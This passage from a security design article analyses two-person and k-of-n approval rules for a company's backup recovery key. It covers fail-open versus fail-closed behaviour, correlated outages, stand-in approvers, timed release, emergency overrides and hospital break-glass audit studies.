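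Certificate authorities, meanwhile, have been closing the OCSP servers that browsers used to query. *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), passed by the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers set common rules, made OCSP optional and required authorities to publish revocation lists. Let's Encrypt, one such authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak, the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the authority which website somebody was visiting. The closure is therefore only weak evidence that the industry had accepted Langley's objection.

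Let's Encrypt also gave up on a version of the check that failed closed. Under "Must Staple", the website had to supply a recent signed answer from the authority along with its certificate, and the browser was to refuse the connection without one. This would have stopped a hotspot owner from defeating the check by blocking the answer. But Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that only "a very small percentage" of its subscribers used it.

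The more promising change is to let certificates expire sooner. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced in January 2026 that any Let's Encrypt user could get certificates lasting 160 hours. A thief who steals the key to one of these can use it for a week at most, and gains nothing by blocking revocation messages. The 2023 ballot therefore exempts such certificates from revocation. Few sites have that protection yet. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* stated in July 2026 that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. The industry's maximum lifetime is falling more slowly. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) set out the proposal to cut it from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The first step, to 200 days, took effect in March 2026, according to Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates*.

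The company could treat its custodians similarly, by letting each one's authority lapse every week unless the other renews it. A thief with a stolen account could then gain at most a week by silencing the colleague who would have cancelled it. But anyone who silenced that colleague for the week would also end the honest custodian's authority, and the vault would stay shut.

### Silencing an approver to block an action

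Some adversaries want to block access. An extortionist who has encrypted a company's database, for example, wants to keep the company from using its recovery key. If the two-person rule fails closed, he can do this without anyone's password by making either custodian unavailable. If he has a 0.5 chance of doing so for each custodian, independently, he succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, compared with 0.5 against a single custodian.

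The same attack can stop a revocation, leaving a thief logged in, or delay a payment past its deadline. In the extreme case, an enemy attacks the national leaders whose order a nuclear force needs. A single outage can also help a thief both steal money and hide the theft. *Zeus Criminals Launch DDoS Attacks to Hide Fraudulent Wire Transfers* (Rashid, 2011) reported an FBI warning about thieves who wired money out of victims' accounts while flooding the bank with internet traffic. The FBI believed the flood was partly a distraction and partly a way to prevent anyone from reversing the transfers, according to NBC News' *Criminals create online traffic jams to cover for bank heists*.

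An adversary can also prolong an outage. The earlier figure of $50,000 for blocking the recovery key was based on the second custodian waking within five hours. If somebody keeps him unreachable for three days, the loss at $10,000 an hour is $720,000, and the threshold for opening the vault on one approval rises from 1 in 1,001 to about 1 in 70. The company's managers will want to open it, and a thief who holds the first custodian's password may have caused the outage for that reason. A longer outage strengthens both the case for opening the vault and the suspicion that somebody is behind the delay. Managers who decide beforehand what to do after three days are less likely to give in to whoever is causing it.

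Some attackers flood phone lines only to extort money. The Los Angeles Times' *VoIP phone hackers pose public safety threat* reported that victims had paid between $500 and $5,000 to end the flooding, and that hospitals and other public-safety lines had become targets. A later IC3 notice warned that flooding an emergency call centre could lead to deaths, and that attackers had moved from recruiting callers on social networks to using automated software.

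An approver can gain the same leverage by not answering. If a rule requires both custodians, either can demand any sum up to the value of the blocked action in exchange for approving it. For the recovery key, that is $10,000 for each hour of delay. For an asset that can never be moved without his approval, it may be close to the asset's full value. He doesn't have to refuse openly, because silence is just as effective and easier to excuse. Dismissing him doesn't supply the missing approval. Proofs that a key holder is absent would not help much either, since he can show that he is present and still decline to sign.

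A duty to approve or refuse within a fixed time, with reasons, at least makes unexplained silence misconduct, but it won't deter an approver who expects to gain more by holding out than his job is worth. Failing open removes that leverage completely. It is the simplest answer to both the flood and the holdout when a wrongful request does little harm, as with disabling an ordinary employee's account. For the recovery key, it would put a thief in the position shown in the s = 1 row of the table.

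### Questions for a review

The reviewer should trace an approval from the vault to the second custodian and back, and list everyone who could interrupt it. These might include the administrators of the approval server, the office network's staff, the phone company and anyone who knows the custodian's number. Any of them can in effect supply the second approval if the rule fails open, or veto the action if it fails closed.

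*Can the requester affect it?* The worst arrangement is for the first custodian to administer the approval server as well, because s is then close to 1 for a thief with her password. The reviewer should also check whether she can replace her colleague's registered phone or device, as the bank fraudsters and the intruders in the 2021 case both did in different ways. Giving the approver a way to answer that doesn't depend on the server can lower s. Duo has a similar feature for Windows called offline access, which users set up beforehand so that they can confirm a login when the system can't reach Duo. A reply in a forum thread by mauricej341 warns that offline access is useless if the software is set to fail open, because it then lets the user in without asking for the offline confirmation.

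*Does an outage raise an alarm elsewhere?* An alarm matters most when the control fails open, since honest users notice nothing. Dburke225 complained of getting no alert when Duo went down and finding nothing about the problem on its status page. The alarm should reach somebody with the authority to stop the action, by a route the outage has not cut. The ordinary outage rate helps in deciding when to raise it. If the second custodian is unreachable 5% of the time, two separate requests for the recovery key should both go unanswered only once in 400 pairs, which is rare enough to justify phoning him at home.

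The reviewer should then disconnect the second approver and make a request, because the control may not do what its settings indicate. Duo (2019) disclosed that changing the offline settings of its Windows software could make a system fail open even though it was set to fail closed. A customer found the defect.

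## How many approvers to name and how many to require

Suppose the company requests its recovery key about ten times a year. With two custodians, each unreachable 5% of the time, roughly one request a year will arrive when both approvals aren't available. The company can make such shortfalls much rarer by naming more approvers than it requires. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of n named approvers can authorise the action, so the plain two-person rule is 2-of-2. If the company named five custodians and required any three, and their absences were independent, it would have to choose between blocking a request and allowing it without enough approvals about once in 86 years.

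### The arithmetic for independent approvers

Let p be the probability that an approver is unreachable and c, as before, the probability that an attacker has compromised a given approver. A rule that fails closed blocks an honest request when fewer than k approvers are reachable:

P(blocked) = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i), for i from 0 to k − 1

An attacker defeats the rule when he has compromised at least k approvers:

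P(defeated) = Σ C(n, i) × c^i × (1 − c)^(n − i), for i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. A 2-of-3 rule, for example, blocks the request if two or three custodians are away, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%. The table uses p = 5% and c = 1%.

| Rule | Blocks an honest request | Attacker can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 1% |
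| 2-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.0298% |
| 3-of-4 | 1.40% | 0.0004% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.098% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.001% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.26% | 0.000005% |

Adding a third custodian while still requiring two makes blocking much rarer but triples the risk of defeat, because the attacker can use any of three pairs. The 3-of-5 rule is better than 2-of-2 on both counts. Five people form ten possible trios, and the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of controlling all three members of a given trio, so the total chance of defeat is about ten in a million, compared with a hundred in a million under 2-of-2. Honest requests are also blocked less often, because three people have to be away at once rather than one.

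A 3-of-5 rule is still better than a 2-of-2 rule when the requester is a custodian, and so is available. The 2-of-2 rule then blocks her 5% of the time, while the 3-of-5 rule blocks her 0.048% of the time. A thief who already has one custodian's password succeeds 1% of the time against 2-of-2 and 0.059% against 3-of-5.

Some products rule out 2-of-2. The cloud provider AWS offers a k-of-n control called multi-party approval, which can protect access to backups much like the company's. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and at least two approvals, and recommends requiring fewer approvals than approvers.

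### Which k is best

How many of the five should have to agree depends on B, the loss from blocking a legitimate request, and U, the loss from allowing an illegitimate one, so the table doesn't settle it. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved the problem for systems whose parts can fail in two ways, such as a relay that may fail to close or fail to open. Sah also had in mind committees whose members may reject a good project or accept a bad one. An approver can likewise be missing for a legitimate request or agree to an illegitimate one.

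Let a now be the share of all requests that are illegitimate, and let β be the ratio of the two expected losses:

β = aU / ((1 − a)B)

Sah proved that the best k is the smallest whole number that is at least

K = (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r), where t = (1 − p)/c and r = p/(1 − c)

With five approvers and the table's rates, t is 95 and r is about 0.0505. Requiring three approvals is best for any β between about 1.2 and 2,190. The range is wide because each further approval is worth requiring only if β is about 1,900 times higher. For the recovery key, where U is a thousand times B, three approvals are best if between about 0.12% and 69% of requests are illegitimate. If the share is lower, two approvals are enough. For disabling an ordinary employee's account, where U is a thousandth of B, one approval is best even if a third of requests are illegitimate.

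The formula applies to identical, independent approvers who are more likely to agree to a legitimate request than to an illegitimate one. If each custodian approves 95% of legitimate requests and 95% of illegitimate ones, their votes don't help tell the two apart. The best choice is then to require no approvals if β is below 1 and all five if β is above 1. A k-of-n rule may also be the wrong design when approvers differ. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* derives conditions on the error probabilities under which such a rule is optimal.

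Computer scientists have a result about majorities that sounds stronger but concerns only availability. A quorum system is a collection of groups, each able to authorise an action, in which any two groups share at least one member. Amir and Wool (1998), in *Optimal availability quorum systems*, restate the known result for members that fail independently and equally often. If each fails less than half the time, a simple majority is the most available quorum system, and if each fails more than half the time, a single member is. Peleg and Wool called these two arrangements "democracy" and "monarchy" (quoted in Brooker, 2021).

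The theorem's case for a majority applies only where separate groups of approvers could approve conflicting actions. It excludes the 2-of-5 rule in the table, which is available more often than 3-of-5, because one pair could approve deleting the backups while another pair approved restoring from them. Where no such conflict can arise, the case for requiring three rests on the risk of compromise, which the theorem leaves out. The result for unreliable members does matter if an adversary is causing the outages. An attacker who can silence each approver 80% of the time, independently, would block a single-approver rule 80% of the time and a 3-of-5 rule 94% of the time.

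Amir and Wool also consider members of unequal reliability. Availability is highest when each member's votes are proportional to log₂((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability that the member is unavailable. A custodian who is away 5% of the time would get about 4.2 votes, and one who is away 20% of the time would get 2. But this weighting also makes the most reliable custodians the most useful to bribe. Equal votes are safer for approvals unless the most reliable people are also the hardest to corrupt.

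### What the extra approvers cost

The company has to find, screen and train five people who understand the backups well enough to spot a bad request, and it may not have that many. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) points out that a requirement for enough authorised users can conflict with other restrictions, so that no assignment of people satisfies them all. Suppose the approval server needs two administrators, and the company sensibly bars them from approving vault requests. A 3-of-5 rule then takes seven qualified people, and a company with only six must relax one of these requirements.

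The effect on delay depends on whether the system contacts custodians all at once or one at a time. Suppose each custodian takes an hour to answer on average, and response times are independent and exponentially distributed. If the system contacts everybody at once, a 2-of-2 rule takes 90 minutes on average because it needs the slower of two replies. A 3-of-5 rule takes 47 minutes because it needs only the third-fastest of five. If the system waits for each reply before contacting the next person, the 3-of-5 rule takes three hours on average and the 2-of-2 rule takes two.

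Asking everybody at once is therefore quicker, but it interrupts five people to get three answers. Rotating requests would mean that each custodian reviews 60% of them instead of all of them. *The Load, Capacity, and Availability of Quorum Systems* deals with a similar problem and treats load as a criterion alongside availability.

With five custodians, each may assume that the others are checking and so become more likely to pass a bad request. This effect is harder to measure. If it raises c from 1% to more than about 2.2%, the 3-of-5 rule becomes easier to defeat than the 2-of-2 rule it replaced. A company can look for the effect by occasionally sending a request that a careful approver should refuse.

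### When several approvers fail together

All these figures assume that one approver's absence doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose instead that some shared failure, a common-cause outage, makes all five custodians unreachable 1% of the time, on top of their separate absences. The 3-of-5 rule then blocks honest requests with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 = 0.0111

or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the figure in the table. The shared cause accounts for nine-tenths of it. Moving to a 4-of-7 rule would bring the total down only to 1.02%, and no number of extra approvers could bring it below 1%. Halving the shared outage would bring it to about 0.6%.

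The same reasoning applies to compromised accounts. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of gaining control of all the approvers' accounts at once, the risk that they defeat a 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.001% to 0.101%. The risk under a 2-of-2 rule would be 0.11%, so the three extra approvers add almost no protection against theft.

A reviewer can look for both problems in the same places:

| What the approvers share | How it silences several | How an attacker could use it |
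|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, the service that checks logins | Nobody can log in to approve | Its administrator resets passwords and votes as each approver |
| Telephone network | Calls and text messages fail | An insider redirects approval codes |
| Building | A fire or power cut sends everybody home | An intruder collects devices from several desks |
| Time zone | Everybody is asleep | A thief picks the hour when tired people answer |
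| Employer | A strike or bankruptcy takes everybody away | A manager orders staff to approve |

Amir and Wool, in *Evaluating Quorum Systems over the Internet* (1996), tracked 14 computers at two Israeli institutions for 191 days. Based on each machine's individual record, five or more would have been down together about 0.04% of the time if failures were independent. The actual figure was 4.5%. Machines on the same part of the network tended to fail in similar ways, which Amir and Wool attributed to shared disk servers, power supplies and maintenance. A power failure once took down all 14 for 12 minutes, even though the two sites were 50 kilometres apart. The rates for these 1990s computers don't carry over to people, but custodians also share power supplies and maintenance windows.

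Absences can coincide even when nothing has broken down. Suppose each of five custodians in one city is unreachable 0.5% of the time during the day and 14% of the time during an eight-hour night. The average is still 5%, but the 3-of-5 rule blocks 2.2% of requests at night and 0.73% over the full 24 hours, six times the figure in the table. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) separates known from unknown unavailability. Nights and booked holidays are known, so the company can plan around them by choosing a custodian in another time zone or refusing to let three take the same week off.

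More generally, no single cause should be able to make more than n − k approvers unavailable, or to compromise k of them. For a 3-of-5 rule, the limit is two people in both cases, so the company needs to spread its five custodians across at least three buildings. If all five work in one building that is cut off 1% of the time, the blocking rate is 1.1%. If they are split two, two and one across three such buildings, and the buildings fail independently, the rate falls to about 0.44%.

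Spreading approvers across locations can also create new ways for approval to fail. In Amir and Wool's measurements, a majority of all 14 machines was unavailable 2.97% of the time, but a majority of the six at one site was unavailable only 1.12% of the time. The network between the sites sometimes broke, leaving neither side with enough machines. A single well-chosen machine at the better site was unavailable 1.25% of the time, almost as good as the majority of six. Approvers in three countries similarly depend on the communication link between them, so the company should give them a second one.

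The identity provider is harder to duplicate than a building. AWS allows only one identity source per account, according to its *Multi-party approval User Guide* (2025). The guide warns that if the region hosting the login service has problems, approvers may temporarily be unable to reach the voting page. Since AWS counts a missing vote as a rejection and closes each request after 24 hours, a long enough regional outage would block every request.

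If the same service manages all the approvers' credentials, one corrupt identity administrator could reset them, vote in the approvers' place and meet any threshold. To prevent this, in February 2026 AWS (2026) began requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code, sent by email, when they vote. The code helps much less if that administrator also runs the approvers' email. The AWS guide's other remedy is an external identity provider, which puts the approvers' passwords under somebody else's control.

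### Stand-ins and people who leave

A company that cannot find five full custodians may appoint stand-ins. If it appoints them in advance, they are additional approvers and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the vault needs one approval from each of two pairs. Each pair consists of a custodian and her deputy, and either can approve at any time. The rule blocks a request only if both members of either pair are away, which happens 0.5% of the time. An attacker must compromise one person in each pair to defeat it, and the probability of that is about 0.04%. This rule is much more available than 2-of-2, but an attacker is four times as likely to defeat it. A 3-of-5 rule needs one more person and is both more available and harder to defeat than the paired rule.

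The company could let deputies act only after the custodian has failed to answer. Apono, a vendor of access-management software, describes a system that passes a request to a backup approver when a time limit expires. A thief who has corrupted the deputy must then also keep the custodian from answering. However, every request made during a real absence has to wait for the time limit to expire. Unlike failing open, this arrangement still requires a second person's approval for access to the key.

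Appointing a stand-in at the time of the request is risky, because whoever chooses the stand-in can strongly influence the decision. If the custodian making the request chooses, a thief with her password can pick an accomplice. If a manager chooses, the thief can impersonate or corrupt the manager. The absent approver would be the natural person to choose, but nobody can reach him. A compromise is for the approvers to agree on a ranked list of deputies beforehand, so that nobody has to choose one when the request arrives.

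The list of approvers needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive action it governs. If one administrator can add names to the 3-of-5 list, an attacker who compromises that administrator can add three of their own accounts and open the vault. The risk of defeat is then at least 1%, about a thousand times the figure in the table. Changing the threshold needs the same protection.

AWS lets an administrator propose changes to an approval team, but the team has to approve them under its existing threshold, and anyone newly invited has to accept. Fireblocks, which provides software that companies use to hold digital assets, requires the workspace owner to approve changes to users and the re-enrolment of devices. This protects the list of approvers, but the owner's absence can hold up every change to it. That is usually tolerable, because a change to the list can wait longer than a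 database recovery.

An attacker might also submit a request first and lower the threshold afterwards. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, prevents this by holding each pending request to the threshold in force when it was created, according to its help page *Policies, approvals, and governance*. The drawback for honest users is that if an approver leaves while a request is pending, relaxing the policy won't release it. Kraken also refuses to lock a policy unless a second member can approve later changes, because otherwise nobody could amend it.

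If changes to the list of approvers need approval under the same rule, enough approvers must remain to approve replacements. According to *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017), Wang and Li call the case where absent people come back dynamic and the case where they do not decremental. The table describes a single moment, so it overstates blocking when a request can stay open until somebody wakes up, and understates it when people have left for good. If one of five custodians leaves and is not replaced, the 3-of-5 rule becomes 3-of-4 and blocks 1.4% of requests. After a second departure it is 3-of-3 and blocks 14.3%, more than the original two-person rule. A third departure leaves too few custodians to open the vault or approve a replacement, so the vault stays closed permanently unless the company has another way in.

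If each custodian has a 15% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, and nobody updates the list, there is a 29% chance that at least three of the five will have left within three years. Under a 2-of-2 rule, the chance of losing at least one custodian in that time is 62%.

AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests, which AWS recommends sending every 90 days. They are meant to catch approvers who have left, were chosen by mistake, or have stopped paying attention. A company using this feature should act on the first failed test. According to AWS's *Update an approval team*, the remaining approvers can remove inactive colleagues and add new ones as long as enough are active to meet the threshold. A 3-of-5 team can therefore replace two missing members through its ordinary procedure, but a 2-of-2 team could not replace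 even one.

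## Timed release and emergency override when nobody answers

A company with only two people who understand its backups can't build a larger pool of approvers, and even under a 3-of-5 rule, sometimes fewer than three approvers are available. Timed release and emergency override are compromises between blocking a request indefinitely and allowing it with too few approvals. A timed release gives people a chance to stop a thief before he gets the key. An override lets one custodian act immediately, but the others may not learn of a theft until it has happened.

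### The steps of a timed release

When a custodian asks for the recovery key, the system records her exact request and locks it so that nobody can alter it after the notices go out. It then notifies everyone who may object and starts a timer of length T. If the second custodian approves before the timer runs out, the vault opens immediately, as it would under the ordinary rule. If anyone objects, the timer stops and the request needs two approvals. If T passes with no answer, the vault opens on the first custodian's approval alone. Minuteman missiles have this kind of timer for when only one control centre votes to launch, and some cryptographic schemes give the holder of an apparently lost key a challenge period to respond.

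The company can let more people object than approve, because an objector can delay the action but can't open the vault. The head of security or an outside monitoring firm could object without knowing much about backups. An attacker then has more people to silence. But each objector can also hold up an honest request, by mistake or for a bribe, so the list shouldn't be very long.

The designer also has to decide when the clock starts. If it starts when the system sends the notices, an attacker can intercept them and wait for the time to run out. Starting it only when the second custodian's phone confirms delivery defeats this attack, but if the phone is lost or destroyed, the clock never starts and the vault stays shut in the case of permanent loss that the timer was meant to solve. A reasonable compromise is to wait for confirmed delivery to at least one other person who is allowed to object.

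### Choosing the delay

T must be longer than the longest outage the company wants to survive, plus time for the returning approver to read the request. Otherwise the vault opens before he has read it. T must also be shorter than the time left before the action becomes useless, or the honest custodian gets her key too late. The table applies both conditions to the company's four actions, using invented figures.

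| Action | Longest outage to survive | Deadline | Workable T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 2 weeks | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| Release the recovery key | 20 hours | 3 days | 24 hours |
| Install an urgent software fix | 8 hours | 4 hours | None |
| Disable a stolen account | 8 hours | A few minutes | None |

Timed release doesn't suit the last two actions, because no delay meets both conditions. The company can let one person authorise disabling an ordinary account, in line with the threshold recommended in the earlier section. For the urgent fix, it needs more approvers or an emergency override.

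To see how often an outage will outlast the delay, suppose that outages last m hours on average and that their lengths are exponentially distributed. The probability that one lasts longer than T is then

P(outage > T) = e^(−T/m)

If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2 hours, about 5% of outages last longer than a 6-hour delay (e^(−3) = 0.0498), and about 6 in a million last longer than a 24-hour delay. With this distribution, the time remaining doesn't depend on how long the custodian has already been away, so the same figures apply from the moment the request arrives.

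A longer delay gives the second custodian more time to return and object, but it also keeps an honest custodian waiting. Let h be the loss for each hour she waits, U the loss if a thief gets the key, and a the probability that a request made during an outage is illegitimate. Suppose the returning custodian always judges correctly. The expected loss is

(1 − a) × h × m × (1 − e^(−T/m)) + a × U × e^(−T/m)

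which rearranges to

(1 − a) × h × m + e^(−T/m) × [a × U − (1 − a) × h × m]

T appears only in the factor e^(−T/m), which shrinks as T grows. If the bracket is positive, a longer delay is always better and the control should fail closed. If it is negative, any delay makes things worse and the control should fail open. This is the same comparison as the B/(B + U) threshold, since h × m is B, the expected loss from waiting out the outage. When outages are purely exponential, no intermediate delay beats both defaults, because the company learns nothing from waiting six hours about how much longer the outage will last.

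A timed release is worth having mainly because some approvers never come back. Suppose that one absence in 1,000 is permanent and the rest are exponential with a mean of 2 hours. After 6 hours of silence, the probability that the custodian has gone for good is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0498)

or about 2%. After 24 hours it is about 99.4%, because hardly any temporary absence lasts that long. A vault that opens after 6 hours would usually be opening while the custodian was merely busy, but one that waits 24 hours opens mostly when he is never going to answer.

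This calculation gives far too low a figure if even a few absences are holidays. If one temporary absence in 100 is a week's holiday instead of a few hours, holidays account for about 46% of the time the custodian is away, and so for the same share of the requests that arrive in that time. Most of those requests arrive with more than a day of the holiday left, so about 39% of all requests made during temporary absences would still be unanswered after a 24-hour delay, compared with the 6 in a million that the exponential formula gives. The company can avoid most of this problem by recording holidays in the system, which can then pass requests to a deputy or lengthen the delay. It should also set T from its own record of absences rather than from their average length.

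### An attacker who can wait

Neither calculation bounds the risk from an attacker. The exponential formula describes outages that end by themselves, but an attacker can choose when to end his. If he floods the second custodian's phone throughout T, the probability that the outage outlasts a 24-hour delay depends on how long he can keep going. The intruders who cut a login system off from its second factor in 2021 could presumably have kept it cut off for another day.

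The earlier formula for a rule that fails open, c² + 2c(1 − c)s, also works for a timed release. Here c is still each approver's chance of compromise, but s is the chance that an attacker can silence everyone who might object for the whole of T. If a 24-hour delay lowers s from 0.5 to 0.05, the risk at c = 1% falls from 1% for failing open to 0.109% for the timed release, which is still about eleven times the risk of a rule that fails closed.

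How much a delay lowers s depends on whether anyone notices the outage. If the custodian or his colleagues have a 10% chance each hour of noticing that something is wrong, an attacker has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of going undetected for 6 hours and an 8% chance of going undetected for 24 hours. If the attacker picks a week when the custodian is hiking out of range, nobody may notice, and a 24-hour delay gives little more protection than a 6-hour one.

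An attacker can also train the people who receive the notices to ignore them, by opening a false request every night and withdrawing it every morning. The system should therefore limit how many requests one person can open, and someone should phone the requester whenever a request is withdrawn.

### What an emergency override should specify

Some emergencies allow no delay. NIST calls for an audited override of automated access control in its control AC-3(10), and leaves each organisation to define the conditions for using it and the roles allowed to do so. Its examples are a threat to human life and an event that threatens an organisation's ability to carry out critical missions or business functions. A company whose main database is down could claim the second. The control requires audit records, but it sets no time limit on the access and doesn't specify whom to notify or when somebody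 must review the records, so the designer has to add those terms.

One possible set for the company's vault is:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may invoke it | Either custodian, with a hardware key kept in the office safe |
| For which action | Restoring the main database while it is down |
| Limits and expiry | The server restores the data without displaying the recovery key; access ends after 4 hours |
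| Who is told at once | The other custodian, the head of security and an outside monitoring firm |
| Who reviews it, and by when | The head of security, by the end of the next working day |

Without the hardware key, an override would be easier to abuse than a control that fails open, because a thief with one custodian's password wouldn't have to stop the other from answering. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on Google's engineering practice by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, recommends restricting the override tightly, in general to the team responsible for keeping the service running. For a network that normally grants no privileges based on location, it suggests allowing the override only from "panic rooms" with extra physical protection. A thief in another country would then need an accomplice in the building.

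Google's rules are stricter, according to its account of its production security, updated in June 2026. Even in an emergency, staff need another person's approval to get into the company's most security-critical services. One person may log in to a machine alone only if the normal route to access has failed. That person uses keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session. In other emergencies, Google relies on finding a second approver, which is easier for a company with a large engineering staff than for one with two custodians when one is unavailable.

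The limits matter most for secrets, because an administrator's access can expire after four hours, but a custodian who has seen the recovery key can still use it next year. If the server performs the restore itself, the custodian never has to see the key. Google uses similar tools, called safe proxies, which run a fixed set of commands on a person's behalf and can require a second approval for the risky ones. Google's temporary grants of wider access typically last less than a day.

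When an emergency calls for commands that nobody foresaw, Barrett and colleagues suggest letting an administrator connect only to the relevant machines, from a computer without internet access, and recording more than usual. They also suggest having a colleague approve each command, but that doesn't help if the override exists because no colleague is available. Narrow limits also make the later review easier. A reviewer can learn more from a record that a custodian "restored backup 214" than from one that she opened a general-purpose session. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get round many tools for recording such sessions.

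The reviewer needs to understand the work and be willing to criticise whoever did it. Google mostly has teams review their own overrides, for example at a weekly meeting, because colleagues can spot when someone requested something they didn't need. A central team looks for outside intruders, since it can connect small oddities from several departments. In a company with two custodians, the only person who understands the backups well enough to review an override may be the colleague who was asleep when it was used. He should explain the technical details to the head of security, who decides whether the override was justified.

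### How often hospital staff use overrides

Hospitals have used overrides heavily, and researchers have counted them. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis having the information matters more than keeping it private. Sometimes the missing approver is the patient. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* proposes a card that lets patients approve requests for their more sensitive records, with a "Break Glass" option for clinicians when the patient is unconscious.

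*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) reports the largest figures, taken from the logs of a record system used by a group of hospitals in the Central Norway Health Region. Staff had basic access rights and could extend them when necessary, subject to later review by an administrator. In March 2006, they did this more than 295,000 times. About 43% of the 12,258 users extended their rights at least once, and they opened about 54% of 99,352 patients' records this way. The paper concludes that these extensions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

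Rostad and Edsberg also found that checking for misuse was infeasible because the log was so large and the reasons staff gave were uninformative. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of a month's 295,000 overrides, they would need about 9,800 hours, or the full-time work of some 60 people. Two people could check a random 3%, but if one override in 1,000 were improper, they would see about 9 of the 295 improper ones. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis that simulated two scenarios, also found that a complete audit would be infeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

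Norwegian guidance nevertheless asks organisations to follow up every override. *Fact sheet 14 Access control* allows an organisation to let authorised users grant themselves access when necessary, but the users must document the justification, and the organisation must treat each incident as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from the normal rules. At the 2006 rate, that would be about 9,500 nonconformities a day, so the requirement is workable only where overrides are rare.

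A later, narrower study, *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, examined access to genetic reports at São João in Porto, Portugal's second-largest hospital. Portuguese law allows only a defined group of health professionals to see genetic information. In May 2009, the hospital began warning anyone outside that group who tried to open a genetic report. The user could give up, or override the restriction by choosing or writing a reason. The study compared the logs from before and after the change.

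| Period | Opened by authorised staff | Opened by others | Others who stopped at the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 to April 2009 | 159 | 842 | No warning yet |
| May 2009 to December 2012 | 567 | 3,071 | 2,537 |

After the change, people outside the authorised group made 5,608 attempts. They went ahead in 55% of them and stopped at the warning in the other 45%. The warning may have prevented fewer improper accesses than that 45% suggests, because some of those who stopped may have come back. The three heaviest users of the override also gave up often, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some people tried several times before going ahead. People outside the group made 84% of successful accesses both before and after the change. The warning may have deterred some casual browsing, but the override remained the usual way to open a genetic report.

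### What the logs can show about misuse

Users cited urgency in 40% of the 3,071 overrides in Porto, and in 27% they claimed that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. In the remaining third, they wrote their own reason, and in about half of those cases they wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If that was true, many of the overrides came from people with an obvious need for the result, and the list of authorised staff was too short. The log shows who opened a report and what reason they gave, but not whether the reason was true.

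Individual records were just as ambiguous. One user gave the same reason all 131 times, that he or she belonged or should belong to the authorised group. That user could have been a specialist whom the hospital had forgotten to add, or someone who chose the reason that was quickest to select. Another user's overrides nearly doubled, from 47 in 2009 and 2010 to 90 in the next two years. The log gives a manager grounds to talk to both users, but not enough information to judge whether either did anything wrong. It also contained six overrides with no reason, although the system was supposed to require one.

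Combining the log with other records can reveal more. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018 for opening, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say it had identified the access. A company could similarly check every override of its vault against records of whether the database was really down.

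Auditing overrides is a much smaller problem for a two-person rule than for a hospital. The company requests its recovery key about ten times a year, so the head of security can spend an hour reviewing each override and still use less than two days a year. Hixny, a health information exchange that handles more requests, states in *User Audits* that it reviews all emergency requests for patients' information. The lesson for the company from Norway and Porto is that an exception easily becomes the normal route when the ordinary rule doesn't fit the work.

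### Routine overrides and hidden workarounds

Opponents of overrides can point to those hospitals. Staff who have a quick way past the second approver may stop trying to reach him. Barrett and colleagues see the same danger at Google, where without a culture of careful auditing an override can become "an everyday occurrence" and the reviews can become rubber stamps. A thief's override would then be hard to notice among all the others.

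The usual reply is that people who can't get past a block openly will do it secretly. Ferreira and colleagues note that users of health records often circumvent access rules to get their work done. In Porto, the number of written reasons fell by almost 60% in 2012 compared with the two previous years. One explanation they consider is that staff had found other routes to the same reports, such as paper documents. Their log recorded only activity inside the system, so it could not confirm this.

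The obvious workaround for a custodian's absence is for the two custodians to give each other their passwords beforehand. A thief who gets into either custodian's files then has both passwords. If each custodian independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the thief's chance of opening the vault rises from 0.01% to 1.99%. The log would show two valid approvals, so nobody would investigate.

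An override that needed only a password would expose the company to the same thief, but someone who saw the notice might stop him. Let q be the probability that a strict block leads the custodians to share passwords, and let d be the probability that a thief who uses the override does his damage before anyone stops him. The risk is c² + 2c(1 − c)q with the strict block and c² + 2c(1 − c)d with the override, assuming the override ends the sharing. The override is therefore safer against theft when d is less than q.

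If an override displays the recovery key, d is close to 1 because the thief can copy it in a moment. A strict block is then at least as safe against theft, however frustrated the custodians are, and only the need to avoid downtime can justify the override. If the override only lets the server restore the database, d may be low enough that the override is safer even when the risk of password sharing is moderate. The hospital studies don't give a value for q, so a designer will have to ask the custodians, who may not admit to sharing passwords.

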